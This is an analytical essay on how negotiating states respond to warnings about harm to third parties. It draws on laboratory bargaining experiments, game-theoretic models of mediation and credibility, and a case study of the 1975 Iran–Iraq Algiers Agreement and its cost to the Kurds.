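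The 16 points could be too low for a state that had never thought about C. In the experiments, most people who cared enough to look had already done so, so supplying the facts had less effect. If A's ministers honestly believe the embankments are harmless, even the considerate ones will keep the clause until somebody tells them otherwise. In the original game, people also had to give up only one dollar to save somebody else four. Had it cost them three dollars, fewer would presumably have paid, whether or not they knew.

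Whether people look at the facts depends heavily on how they are offered. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies that used the original game and found that between 16 and 73 per cent of participants stayed ignorant. In one experiment the rate fell sharply when people had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they would see the facts unless they declined. Time pressure made avoidance more common. Some people also stay ignorant because they are not paying attention, rather than because they want an excuse. These findings suggest putting the flood estimate in the papers that ministers will read anyway, well before the last night of the talks, rather than asking whether they want a briefing.

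In Larson and Capra's conflict version, three-fifths of those who looked at the facts still took the $6. Larson and Capra suggested that these people felt less guilty because the recipient could not tell whether they had known. A is in the same situation after a private warning, since C sees the water but not the briefing. However, this result comes from only a handful of students, and in the original experiment just a quarter of those who looked took the $6.

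### When two people have to agree

A treaty needs two signatures, so either state can protect C by refusing the clause. Dana and colleagues tested a game with this structure, in which two people chose at the same time and the harmful outcome occurred only if both picked it. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that 65 per cent of these deciders picked the selfish option, compared with 26 per cent of people deciding alone.

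This would leave C worse off, but Kirchkamp and Strobel could not fully reproduce it. In their experiment, two deciders earned 6 units each and left the third person 1 if both chose selfishly. Otherwise, all three got 5. Selfish choices were somewhat more common in pairs than among people deciding alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with about three times as many participants per group as in the original study. Deciders in pairs felt less responsible for the outcome, by 14 points on a 100-point scale, but not significantly less guilty.

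In these games the pairs could not negotiate. *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) reports an experiment much closer to the river talks. It involved 144 students in Vienna, in six sessions of 24. In each session, 16 students bargained in pairs, with a new partner in most rounds, and the other 8 were third persons with no influence on the result. Each pair had two minutes to divide 72 points, worth about €10, among themselves and one third person. They could send as many offers as they liked, but only as numbers. If they failed to agree, all three got nothing. The students played 20 rounds and were paid for three of them, picked at random.

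Schwaninger left out the first five rounds, in which people were still learning. Of the remaining 720 negotiations, 703 ended in agreement, and the third person received something in 456 of them (65 per cent). In 429 of those 456 (94 per cent), the two bargainers kept exactly equal shares. The most common outcomes were that the third person got nothing (35 per cent of negotiations) or a full third of the points (24 per cent).

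Bargainers changed partners between rounds, and the same person could be generous to a third person in one round and stingy in the next. On average, a bargainer's most generous agreement gave a third person 21 points more than their least generous one, which is nearly the difference between nothing and an equal share.

### Why each gives only if the other does

Schwaninger explains this with a model of inequality aversion that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. A person likes money but dislikes earning less than others, and to a lesser degree dislikes earning more. She compares herself with each other person separately, which is why economists call it pairwise. With three people, her utility is

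u = y − α·(total amount she is behind)/2 − β·(total amount she is ahead)/2

Here y is her own payoff, α is her dislike of being behind, and β is her dislike of being ahead. In the model, β must be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α.

Ana, a hypothetical bargainer, has α = 0.9 and β = 0.7, so she dislikes inequality a good deal. She is bargaining with Ben over what to leave for Carla.

| Ana, Ben, Carla | Ana's utility |
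|---|---|
| 36, 36, 0 | 36 − 0.7 × 18 = 23.4 |
| 24, 36, 12 (Ana pays alone) | 24 − 0.9 × 6 − 0.7 × 6 = 14.4 |
| 30, 30, 12 (they split the cost) | 30 − 0.7 × 9 = 23.7 |
| 24, 24, 24 | 24 |

Carla gets 12 points in both middle rows. Ana ends up slightly better off than she started if Ben pays half, and much worse off if she pays for it all herself.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. Starting from 36, 36, 0, each point Ana gives alone changes her utility by −1 + β − α/2, which is always negative because β is below 1. If Ben matches her point for point, Carla gains two points for each one Ana gives up, and Ana's utility changes by −1 + 1.5β, which is positive if β is above two-thirds.

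Ben has to agree as well. Schwaninger assumes that the pair choose the division with the highest product of their two utilities, which is the mathematician John Nash's standard prediction for two people with equal bargaining power. Suppose Ben's β is only 0.45. He values a 36, 36, 0 split at 27.9 and an equal three-way split at 24. The products are 23.4 × 27.9 = 653 for leaving Carla with nothing and 24 × 24 = 576 for the equal split, so Carla gets nothing. If Ana's β were 0.9 instead, she would value the 36, 36, 0 split at only 19.8. Its product would fall to 552, below 576, and Carla would get 24. Whether Ben agrees to give Carla a third of the money or nothing therefore depends on Ana's β, even though his own stays the same.

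The model accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in what third persons received. The better of two rival models, in which people compare themselves only with the average, accounts for 69 per cent.

The 94 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because two people with equal power usually split things equally whether or not anyone else is involved. In Schwaninger's data, they also did so in roughly 84 per cent of the agreements that left the third person with nothing. The offers are better evidence. Bargainers made 890 counteroffers that would have given the third person more. The proposer suggested that both bargainers pay equally in 57 per cent of these, and that the other bargainer pay more in 39 per cent. The proposer volunteered to pay the larger share in only 31 (3.5 per cent), and 21 of those just corrected a standing offer that had favoured the proposer.

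People also seem to insist on equal sacrifice mainly when they bargain. In *The bystander effect in an N-person dictator game*, Panchanathan, Frankenhuis and Silk had several people give money to the same recipient, and found that each gave less when there were more givers. But Schwaninger reports that when these people chose their gifts independently, 36 per cent gave more to make up for another giver's selfishness, and only 13 per cent gave in proportion to what the other gave. When givers could talk and had to keep their promises, they ended up with equal shares in 75 per cent of agreements. A state that would lower its own embankment if it were deciding alone may therefore refuse to do so as a concession in negotiations.

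### A remedy that costs both about the same

In the first section, a holding basin would have removed 25 of the 30 units of harm to C, at a cost to A of 2. If the basin is on A's land and A pays for it, B keeps its full gain and A falls behind. Schwaninger's results suggest that A might refuse even if its officials would gladly match a sacrifice by B. A mediator who warns both states should therefore propose a remedy that costs each about the same, such as a basin on each bank, or a single basin for which B pays A half the cost.

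Rivals presumably hate falling behind each other more than strangers do, which in the model means a high α. A high α makes a lone concession even less attractive, but it doesn't affect a matched one, because neither side falls behind. So if the model is right, C need not lose out just because A and B are rivals. Nobody seems to have tested this with bargainers who dislike each other.

Splitting the cost equally matters less when a remedy does a lot of good for its cost. Schwaninger's bargainers could only transfer points one for one. If each point Ana gave were worth three to Carla, giving alone would change Ana's utility by −1 + 2β − α/2, which is −0.05, so she would nearly break even. The basin spares C more than 12 units for every unit it costs A, so a reasonably decent government might build it without waiting for B. The mediator should therefore worry most about matching costs when the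 remedy is expensive relative to its benefit.

The two states may also disagree about what "equal" means. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of students each stuffed ten envelopes, at pay rates the experimenter had openly set at random. The better-paid student in each pair then divided their joint earnings and kept 59 per cent on average. Afterwards these students divided money between two strangers in the same positions, with no stake of their own, and still favoured the better-paid one. People who had not first divided their own earnings split the strangers' money equally. Apparently some of the students had talked themselves into the rule that suited them. States A and B may likewise come to hold sincere but different views of the fair way to share the bill, with A favouring length of riverbank and B the value of the farmland protected.

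Two people who share a cost equally may still choose not to pay it. *Organisational structure, communication and group ethics* (Ellman and Pezanis-Christou, 2007) describes an experiment in which two people ran an imaginary firm and always split its profits equally. If they spent nothing on reducing harm, they earned €5 each and an outsider lost €6. Each euro they spent cost them 50 cents apiece and was worth €1.20 to the outsider, up to a limit of €6. In some firms the two had to agree on how much to spend, while in others one was the boss and the subordinate could only accept the plan or quit. Quitting left all three with nothing.

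When partners could chat, firms that decided by consensus harmed the outsider more than firms with a boss did. Without chat, there was no difference. In consensus firms without chat, the more generous partner gave way faster than the more selfish one. That pattern disappeared with chat, but the messages suggested that talking had drawn the partners together at the outsider's expense. Rival states may be less prone to this than the students in the experiment. Still, a mediator who spends months building trust between A and B might also make it easier for them to agree on something that hurts C.

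### Unequal power, and an audience

In 1998 the economists Werner Güth and Eric van Damme published a three-person ultimatum game in which the bargainers, unlike Schwaninger's, had unequal power. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum among herself, a responder and a passive third person. If the responder accepts, all three get what she proposed, and if he refuses, nobody gets anything. The responder can therefore protect the third person by giving up his own share.

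Schwaninger reports that most pairs began by agreeing on equal thirds. Over the rounds, the proposers learned to use their power, and the responders cared much more about their own share than about the third person's. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou think the struggle over the division took up all of the players' attention. If so, A and B may not listen to a mediator's warning while they are still fighting over the main terms. They may pay more attention after those terms are settled, but they will also be less willing to reopen the deal.

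Sääksvuori and Ramalingam (2015) used the same game in *Bargaining under Surveillance* to test whether an audience helps the third person. They ran it with 384 people at the University of East Anglia in Norwich and the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena. Before proposing how to divide 29 units, each worth one euro or one pound, the proposer chatted with the responder for up to three minutes. In some groups the third person could read the chat as it happened, and the other two knew this.

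Being watched made no detectable difference to how much the third person received. Third persons received an average of 4.94 units in the 31 groups without an observer and 4.48 in the 25 groups with one. All 25 observed groups were in Jena, but the researchers found no significant difference in how people divided the money in the two places. Given the spread of the results, the experiment could have missed an increase of about one unit, but probably not a much larger one. The third persons had expected to gain from watching, and in versions where they could buy the right to watch, a large majority were willing to pay.

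With or without an observer, the bargainers knew exactly what they were doing to the third person, and she found out what she got. The observer's presence only meant that someone who did not know who they were and could not punish them also learned how they had talked about it. In the terms of the decision rule, p was 1 but R was close to zero. The result suggests that embarrassment in front of an anonymous victim has little effect. It is little evidence of what happens when voters or allies find out, which the section on private and public pressure covers.

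### From students to governments

None of these experiments used diplomats or ministers, and most of the sums were small. Levitt and List's warning that people act more generously in the laboratory than outside it applies to all of them.

Some experiments used larger sums and participants who were not students. Spiekermann describes one that Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner ran through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*, with 701 members of the public. They had either €1,000 or €3,000 to share with a stranger, and one randomly chosen pair received real money. Among people with €3,000, 2.6 per cent gave exactly €500, half of the smaller sum, when the stranger would learn how much there had been to share. When the stranger would not learn it, 7.6 per cent did. So a few people used the chance to appear fair, even with thousands of euros at stake, but the great majority did not.

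A government is also a group, and groups may treat outsiders worse than individuals do. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite an experiment in which people gave away 23 per cent of their money when deciding alone, but only 11 per cent when deciding in teams of three. Other experiments found no such drop, and an early one found teams more generous, so Schwaninger does not consider the difference robust. Evidence from real organisations is thin. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou mention research showing that German firms whose workers have a legal right to take part in management pollute less than comparable firms, which is evidence against the idea that involving more people always makes a group more selfish.

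Officials bargain on behalf of others, which probably lowers their w relative to that of all these participants. A student who takes the extra dollar keeps it and has to see herself as someone who took it, whereas a minister who keeps the embankment clause does it for farmers who need the land and can regard it as his duty. Kirchkamp and Strobel list this among the reasons psychologists give for selfishness in groups, where a member can tell himself that the others benefit too.

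The bargainers' tendency to match each other's sacrifices may carry over to states better than their level of generosity does. *I Share, if You Share* (Schwaninger 2019), an earlier version of the Vienna paper, compares the bargainers to European Union governments deciding how to distribute asylum seekers. It cites research showing that citizens care a lot about whether other countries take their fair share, not only about the policy's consequences. It also cites experimental markets in which buyers and sellers could pay extra for a product that did not harm an outsider, and split the extra cost equally. However, EU members are partners more than rivals, and they negotiate under a good deal of public attention.

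The laboratory experiments also don't test whether negotiators would believe a warning. Participants had little reason to doubt the payoff table, but a government that receives a flood map from a foreign mediator may suspect that the map is wrong or that the mediator is secretly helping the other side.

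## Mediators in international crises: when states believe what they are told

Most political science research on whether governments believe mediators is about crises between states. In these crises, the mediator usually tells a government about its rival's strength or resolve, and seldom about harm to anyone outside the talks.

### Three styles of mediation

Much of the evidence comes from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, whose records begin in 1918. *Cultural Influences on Mediation in International Crises* (Inman, Kishi and colleagues, 2014) explains that an event counts as an international crisis if hostile words or acts between states change or intensify, fighting becomes more likely, and this destabilises their relationship and challenges the international system. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites ICB figures showing that mediators took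 part in 30 per cent of crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those from 1990 onwards.

Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, found that crises with a mediator more often ended in compromise and agreement, and tended to leave less tension behind. When they had people negotiate simulated crises, the participants with a mediator reached agreement more often, finished sooner and were happier with the result. A later book of the same title by Wilkenfeld and colleagues includes simulation scenarios based on a crisis between Ecuador and Peru.

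The book, Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues (2006), *Mediating International Crises*, distinguishes three styles of mediation. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared their effects in the ICB data:

| Style | What the mediator does | Where it had the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Helps the parties communicate | Lasting reduction of tension |
| Formulating | Proposes possible agreements | None of the three outcomes |
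| Manipulating | Uses leverage | Reaching a formal agreement; helping to end the crisis |

A mediator who only warns A and B about the flood is closest to facilitating. If she also proposes a holding basin, she is formulating. Neither style produced the most agreements, but, as with the court research, more agreement does not mean success for C. None of the three outcomes measures what happened to people outside the talks.

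Agreements that depend on leverage may also be fragile. Kyle Beardsley, a political scientist who now co-directs the ICB project, argued in *Agreement without peace?* (2008) that mediators can create artificial incentives to settle, which weaken as the mediators' influence fades. His later essay, *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013), gives the example of the Arusha Accords of 1993. Outside powers pressed the two sides in Rwanda's civil war to accept the accords by promising a peacekeeping force. Arusha would count as a success in a tally of signed agreements, but the force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected. In Beardsley's account, this left many Tutsi and moderate Hutu vulnerable to militias that had no part in the peace process.

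The same essay also describes a successful mediator who had no leverage. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, helped the Indonesian government and the Free Aceh Movement, a rebel group, reach a lasting settlement. But the 2004 tsunami and Indonesian military gains had already given both sides reasons to settle, and Beardsley doubts that weak mediators can do much unless the parties are already inclined to compromise. Similarly, a warning about C would probably mostly affect governments that were already close to giving up the clause.

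Some evidence suggests that a mediator's credibility matters separately from its power. According to Peace Science Digest, a study of civil wars found that a mediator's capabilities helped most in getting an agreement signed, but agreements lasted more than twice as long when the mediator had "credibility leverage".

### Which crises get a mediator

Governments decide whether to accept a mediator, and mediators decide which crises to enter, so mediators are no more randomly assigned to crises than mediators' opinions were to cases in the American courts. Beardsley's dissertation, *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006), shows how this can make mediation look more or less effective than it is. President Carter received enormous credit for the 1978 Camp David Accords between Egypt and Israel, but five wars had already taught both countries how much they lost by fighting, and President Sadat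 had already taken the political risk of visiting Jerusalem. A series of mediators failed in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1998 and 2002, but any mediator would have struggled to get agreement among the seven states and several rebel groups fighting there.

Beardsley estimated that mediation raised the chance of a crisis ending in a treaty, armistice or ceasefire by 32 percentage points in the ICB data, or 36 points after he accounted for the conditions that lead to mediation. The same adjustment raised his estimate from 11 points to 43 in SHERFACS, a data set that divides disputes into phases.

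The estimates rose because the crises differed in how hard they were to settle. Crises with many obstacles to a bargain were less likely to be mediated but more likely to end in a formal agreement, since easier ones could fade away without one. A simple comparison of mediated and unmediated crises therefore makes mediation look less useful than it is. Still, an estimate that nearly quadruples when the statistical model changes is an unreliable basis for prediction.

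Among mediated crises alone, the balance of power between the rivals seemed to have no bearing on whether mediation worked. Once Beardsley corrected for how crises came to have mediators, mediation appeared more effective between states of similar strength. To get this result, he had to assume that the unmeasured influences on whether mediation happened and on whether it succeeded were perfectly correlated, but he reports that the findings on style and formal agreements hold up after this correction.

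Any list of private warnings would have the same problem, because mediators probably warn the governments they expect to listen, and a government that ignored a warning has little reason to mention it.

### The trouble with wanting only peace

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a biased mediator is often more credible than an impartial one. An impartial mediator is hard to believe when it tells one side to make a concession because its opponent is determined and will fight, since a mediator who cares only about avoiding war would want to say this whether or not it is true.

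A bargaining example from Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, helps show why. Two states dispute a territory worth 1. The claimant would win a war 40 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.3 to it. The rival would lose either 0.1 or 0.5 by fighting, with equal probability, and only the rival knows which. The claimant demands a share, and the rival either accepts or fights.

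A determined rival, whose cost is 0.1, will give up at most 0.5 of the territory, while a reluctant one will give up as much as 0.9. The claimant can demand 0.5 and be sure of peace. If it demands 0.9, it has an even chance of getting 0.9 or a war worth 0.3, which averages 0.6. It therefore demands 0.9, and war follows half the time.

Suppose a mediator has information about the rival that is right nine times in ten, and it indicates that the rival is reluctant. If she says so and the claimant believes her, the claimant demands 0.9 and there is a one-in-ten chance of war. If she instead says the rival is determined, and is believed, the claimant demands 0.5 and there is no chance of war. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore say the rival is determined. Since she would say this whatever she knew, the claimant learns nothing from it and gambles as before.

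A mediator who wants the claimant to do well behaves differently. When the rival is probably reluctant, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.84 to the claimant, so she will not persuade it to demand only 0.5. When the rival is probably determined, the same demand is worth only 0.36, so she will advise caution. The claimant can believe bad news from her because she would not have invented it. In Fey and Ramsay's summary of Kydd's result, the mediator needs enough bias, but not too much. This is presumably because a mediator who cares mostly about the claimant's gains would play down the danger of war.

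Several replies to Kydd accept part of this argument. Fey and Ramsay cite a model by Robert Rauchhaus in which impartial mediators can also be believed under some conditions. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add that mediators from democracies face higher audience costs for deceiving the parties, because their countries' media are more likely to find out. This would do less to make a private warning believable, since journalists cannot easily check a statement they don't know about.

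Bias can also keep a mediator out of the talks. Inman and colleagues found that states with very different cultures were less likely to have a mediator in a crisis, though cultural difference had no effect on whether tension later fell. One reason they suggest is that at least one side will suspect the mediator of favouring the other. In the *Biased Mediation* model, disputants with a lot of private information accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great, and the mediator can then be as effective as an unbiased one.

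### Where the mediator's information comes from

Fey and Ramsay make the more basic objection that a real mediator often knows only what the two sides have told her, whereas Kydd's already knows something about the rival. If the two sides expect her to pass on what she hears, they have the same reason to lie to her as to each other. They can safely be honest with her if they know she cannot credibly pass anything on, but then her knowledge is useless. Fey and Ramsay prove that when states are unsure of each other's costs or resolve, such a mediator can bring about only outcomes that the two sides could have reached by talking directly.

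In their theory, then, a mediator who works by giving information needs her own source of it. Their example is Robert Gates's mission to India and Pakistan in 1990. Gates shared findings from American intelligence and war games that indicated neither country would gain from a war. Fey and Ramsay also reanalyzed data on 688 disputes between states, which an earlier study had used to show that mediation promotes peaceful settlement. When they separated mediators by style, those who only passed on information and had no independent source of it had no significant effect.

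A mediator who warns about a flood is better placed because her engineers can survey the valley, so she does not have to ask A or B how deep the water will be. She may even know more than the states, which had no reason to study C. Gates, however, warned the two governments about their own losses from a war, as mediators in this research nearly always do.

### A mediator who keeps some things vague

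Hörner and colleagues are more optimistic about a mediator who has no information of her own and no power to enforce a settlement. In their model, each side hides its strength, which affects what the other side would get from a war, whereas Fey and Ramsay's states hide their own costs or resolve. This difference allows a mediator to help by being deliberately vague.

This example uses the simplified version of the model tested in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020). Two states dispute something worth 1, which a war would shrink to 0.7. Each state is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own type. In a war, a strong state takes all of the 0.7 from a weak one, while two states of the same type get 0.35 each. Without further information, a strong state expects 0.525 from fighting, so it will refuse an equal split of 0.5 each.

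Each state tells the mediator its type in confidence, and she follows these rules:

- If both say they are weak, she proposes an equal split.
- If one says it is strong and the other weak, she proposes 0.7 for the strong one in five cases out of eight, and an equal split in the other three.
- If both say they are strong, she proposes an equal split half the time and otherwise walks out, which leads to war.

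A strong state that is offered half cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong, so its expected payoff from war is exactly 0.5 and it has no reason to refuse. A weak state has no reason to pretend to be strong, because the mediator might walk out and leave it to fight a strong opponent. War happens in 12.5 per cent of cases, the lowest rate that even an arbitrator with full power to enforce her decisions could achieve.

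If the mediator always gave the strong state 0.7 when the other was weak, weak states would be more tempted to lie. To keep them honest, she would have to walk out on 80 per cent of the pairs in which both states said they were strong, and war would happen in 20 per cent of all cases. States also have a reason to hide weakness in direct talks, because admitting it invites a bigger demand from the opponent. Hörner and colleagues show that a mediator who keeps confidences can do better than simple forms of direct talk when war is very destructive or the states know little about each other.

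A mediator must be willing to walk out, even when staying might produce a deal. Hörner and colleagues concede that if she cannot commit to this, mediation may work no better than direct talks.

Casella and colleagues tested this game in the laboratory. Some pairs sent messages about their strength to each other, while others sent them to a mediator. In the main comparison, the mediator was a computer that followed the best possible rules, and the participants knew this. People were more honest with the mediator, and especially more willing to admit weakness, but peace was no more common than in direct talks.

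One reason is that the theoretical result is very sensitive to small amounts of lying. In the example above, suppose one weak state in ten claims to be strong. A strong state offered an equal split is then slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, so it expects about 0.503 from fighting. It gains only 0.003 by refusing, but the refusal still starts a war. Casella and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where people's departures from the best strategy each reduced their own payoffs only slightly but together caused a lot of conflict. The game also has other equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour), many of them less peaceful.

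For the river talks, the finding about honesty is probably more useful. A might tell a discreet mediator what its engineers expect to happen in C, even if it would never admit this in front of B. The mediator would then know whether A was already aware of what her map shows. But the vagueness that helps rivals settle does not help C, which needs the states to know how large the harm is.

### How much a mediator can credibly say about C

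A mediator who wants to protect C has a reason to exaggerate the flood, just as Kydd's mediator has a reason to exaggerate the rival's determination. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model that shows how much an adviser with such an incentive can communicate. They were not writing about mediators or third-party costs, so the application to C below is an original illustration with invented numbers.

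Suppose the harm to C is a number from 0 to 1, and A and B think every value is equally likely. They choose a response, also from 0 to 1, where 0 leaves the clause alone and 1 removes it. They want the response to equal the harm, and the mediator wants it to exceed the harm by b. The loss to the states, and likewise to the mediator, is the square of the distance between the chosen response and the one they want. The mediator knows the harm and can say anything about it, and the states cannot check whether the mediator's claim is true.

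Suppose b is 0.1 and the harm is 0.4. If the states believed exact figures, the mediator would say 0.5 to get the response she wanted. The states would know this and subtract 0.1 from whatever she said, so she would add more, and no exact figure would be credible.

The mediator can still send a cruder message, such as whether the harm is below or above 0.3. The states respond with the midpoint of the range she reports, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the harm is 0.2, she would like a response of 0.3. Telling the truth gets her 0.15, which is 0.15 too low, while lying gets her 0.65, which is 0.35 too high, so she tells the truth. At a harm of exactly 0.3 she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the dividing line has to be at 0.3.

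In general, with two statements the dividing line is at

t = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, no set of three or more statements would be credible. The table shows the most informative credible statements for different values of b:

| b | What the mediator can credibly distinguish | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, above 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3, above 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 |
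| 0.2 | Below 0.1, above 0.1 | 0.05, 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.5 |

The mediator loses most when the harm is severe. At b = 0.1, the states respond to a harm of 0.95 just as they would to a harm of 0.35, because she would use the same words for both. At b = 0.25 or more, they ignore her and respond as if the harm were 0.5, their prior average.

In this example, A and B care about C, but somewhat less than the mediator does, and b measures the gap. This is more realistic than assuming they don't care at all, in which case they would want a response of 0 however large the harm, and nothing the mediator said about its size would matter. So the less a government cares about C, the less it can believe from a mediator who cares a great deal.

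Many mediators have the opposite bias, because they want a signed treaty and would prefer that the parties not worry too much about the neighbours. If b is −0.1, the dividing line moves to 0.7. "Above 0.7" is now a credible warning, and it produces a response of 0.85. If the harm is 0.95, C does better with this mediator than with one who leans 0.1 in its favour, whose strongest warning produces a response of 0.65. As in Kydd's argument, a warning is more convincing when the mediator would rather not give it.

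### Evidence that the states can check

These limits apply only to statements that the states cannot verify. If the mediator can give them survey data and a flood model that their own engineers can run, they do not have to trust her motives. They then respond to a harm of 0.8 with a response of 0.8, even if b is 0.25 or more. The predictions in the Mexico City labour court were partly verifiable in this way, since they came from the court's own files.

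Checkable evidence also makes silence informative. Suppose A and B know that the mediator has a complete survey of the harm, and would respond to her silence with 0.5. If she wants a large response, she will show them the survey whenever the harm is above 0.5. They will then realise that silence means the harm is at most 0.5, and respond to it with less. She then has a reason to reveal somewhat smaller harms too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until she reveals almost everything. Unravelling fails if the states are unsure whether she has a survey, because she may be silent for lack of evidence.

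A survey can still be biased. The mediator could model only the wettest spring in fifty years, or measure only the two lowest valleys. A and B can guard against this by choosing the measurements themselves or sending their own engineers, but more people would then know about the flood and might leak the information.

States face a similar credibility problem with each other. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), a study of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, notes that governments try to make threats and promises believable by arranging to suffer if they don't follow through. A mediator could do something similar by staking her professional reputation on a forecast and agreeing that the parties may publish it if it proves wrong. But nobody can check the forecast until the treaty is in force, or at all if the states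 drop the clause.

A flood forecast is easier for engineers to check than most warnings about third parties. No survey can establish beforehand how a government will treat a minority once a neighbouring state stops protecting that minority, or whether an ally will lose confidence after a deal made without it. When a warning concerns such harm, the states have to rely much more on their opinion of the person giving it.

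## The 1975 Algiers Agreement between Iran and Iraq and its cost to the Kurds

On 6 March 1975 Iran and Iraq, which had come close to war over the previous year, settled their border dispute, and Iran stopped supporting a Kurdish revolt inside Iraq. Within two weeks the Kurdish leader had given up. The Kurds were the third party that bore the cost of the agreement. Several governments had long understood that such an outcome was possible, so the case bears on what a warning can do when the negotiators already know about the harm.

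### What each side got

The Kurds of northern Iraq had fought the government in Baghdad on and off since 1961, under Mustafa Barzani. He signed an autonomy agreement with Saddam Hussein in 1970, lost faith that Baghdad would honour it, and called the Kurds to arms again in March 1974. According to Korn's *The Last Years of Mustafa Barzani* (1994), the Shah of Iran gave Barzani plenty of money and some weapons. Israel mainly provided training, and the United States secretly gave money and paid for some of the arms Iran delivered.

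The CIA's *The Implications of the Iran–Iraq Agreement* (1975) sets out the terms. The southern part of the border follows the Shatt al-Arab, the river that ships use to reach Iran's Abadan refinery. Iraq had claimed the river up to the Iranian shore but accepted a border down the middle of the shipping channel. Both states promised to stop subversives from crossing the border. The public text did not mention Iranian military aid to the Kurds, because Iran had always denied giving any, but the CIA concluded that the Shah had secretly promised to end it.

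Algeria mediated the agreement. The Shah and Saddam Hussein met in Algiers during a summit of oil-exporting countries, and they agreed to stay in touch with Algeria's president, Houari Boumédiène, while they carried out the deal. The CIA's account of the bargain mentions no warning from Boumédiène about the Kurds. There might have been one that is missing from American files, since the agreement surprised even the American ambassador in Tehran. But the parties would have learned little from such a warning.

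Iraq made concessions to end the Kurdish revolt, so a mediator could not have spared the Kurds that defeat without removing Iraq's reason to sign. The suffering of civilians and defeated fighters was more like the flood in the river example, a side effect that A and B would gladly have avoided if they could do so without giving anything up. Iraq could in principle have had its victory with less of that suffering.

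### Who foresaw it, and whom they told

Much of what is known about the American side comes from *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992), a complete edition of the House Select Committee on Intelligence's January 1976 report. The committee, under Representative Otis Pike, disguised Iran as "our ally" and the Kurds as an "ethnic group", but quoted extensively from secret cables.

President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, agreed to help the Kurds in 1972 as a favour to the Shah. The CIA and the State Department had rejected similar proposals three times in the previous two years. American aid was about $16 million, much less than Iran's, but Barzani distrusted the Shah and trusted the United States. The committee concluded that Washington was in effect guaranteeing that the Shah would not suddenly stop supporting him.

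The CIA had reason to doubt that guarantee almost from the start. In October 1972, two months into the operation, it reported in a memo that the Shah had apparently told Iraq, through another country's foreign minister, that he would let peace prevail if Iraq publicly gave up an earlier border treaty. He made a similar bargain in 1975. In a March 1974 memo, the CIA observed that neither Iran nor the United States wanted the Kurdish conflict resolved "one way or the other".

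Kissinger also knew how much the Kurds depended on Iran. In October 1974, Barzani described heavy losses and asked for anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons (Barzani, 1974, *Text of General Mulla Mustafa Barzani's Letter to Secretary Kissinger*). In its covering memo, the CIA explained that he was defending the only route by which Iran could send large quantities of supplies. If he lost the area, he could at best keep fighting on a drastically reduced scale.

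The nearest thing to a warning came in January 1975, when Yigal Allon, Israel's foreign minister, told Kissinger that the Shah seemed to be playing his own game and that abandoning the Kurds would be a crime. However, Allon was speaking to the United States, the Kurds' other patron, not to Iran or Iraq, and Israel had its own interest in keeping the Iraqi army busy in the mountains.

Kissinger had a chance to pass the point on to the Shah about two weeks before the deal. A Ford Library list of Kissinger's public appearances records a press conference the two men gave in Zurich on 18 February. Around the same time, his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, sent President Ford a secret memorandum, which the State Department's published documents trace to a White House file on the Kurds. The meeting and the memorandum alone do not establish that Kissinger cautioned the Shah. If he did, it was probably not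 mainly for the Kurds' sake. Less than a year earlier, as Helms (1974) reported from Tehran, Kissinger had asked the Shah to keep up military pressure on Iraq until there was some disengagement between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights.

Few others could have warned the Shah, because few knew he was about to drop the Kurds. As late as November 1974, Richard Helms, the American ambassador and a former head of the CIA, was relaying the Shah's hope that Kissinger would get the Kurds arms from Israel. The CIA believed that the Shah consulted no major figures before dropping them, and described most of his advisers as "yes-men". Korn recounts that Helms stood at Tehran airport with Iranian ministers who were as puzzled as he was. The Shah stepped off the plane and, while still on the tarmac, ordered an end to all aid to the Kurds.

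The Shah knew that the Kurds could not hold out for long without his support, but he may have misjudged what Iraq would do next. The CIA had some evidence that he thought Saddam Hussein had promised at least a temporary freeze in the fighting, and possibly talks with the Kurds. Instead, Baghdad immediately ordered an all-out offensive. If the evidence is right, the Shah underestimated the harm, and a well-informed mediator could have told him something he didn't know.

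### Appeals after the deal

The Kurds learned of the agreement too late to influence it. The House Select Committee on Intelligence quotes a CIA cable about an Iranian intelligence officer who visited Kurdish headquarters on 5 March. He told the Kurds that the border was closing, that they could expect no more help, and that they should settle with Iraq on whatever terms they could get. According to Korn, the Shah did not see Barzani until 11 March, when he promised to keep the border open for another thirty days and to give jobs to Kurds who crossed it. When Barzani's doctor and deputy, Mahmoud Osman, began to protest, the Shah cut him off and said there was nothing to discuss.

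On 10 March Barzani wrote to Kissinger, by then secretary of state. He said the United States had a "moral and political responsibility" to the Kurds, and asked it to press Iraq to stop the offensive and open talks. He also wanted Iran to allow enough support for his men to keep fighting, at least as guerrillas. The same day, the CIA's station chief in the region warned headquarters that thousands of lives were in danger and that the Kurds would probably go public if they felt abandoned.

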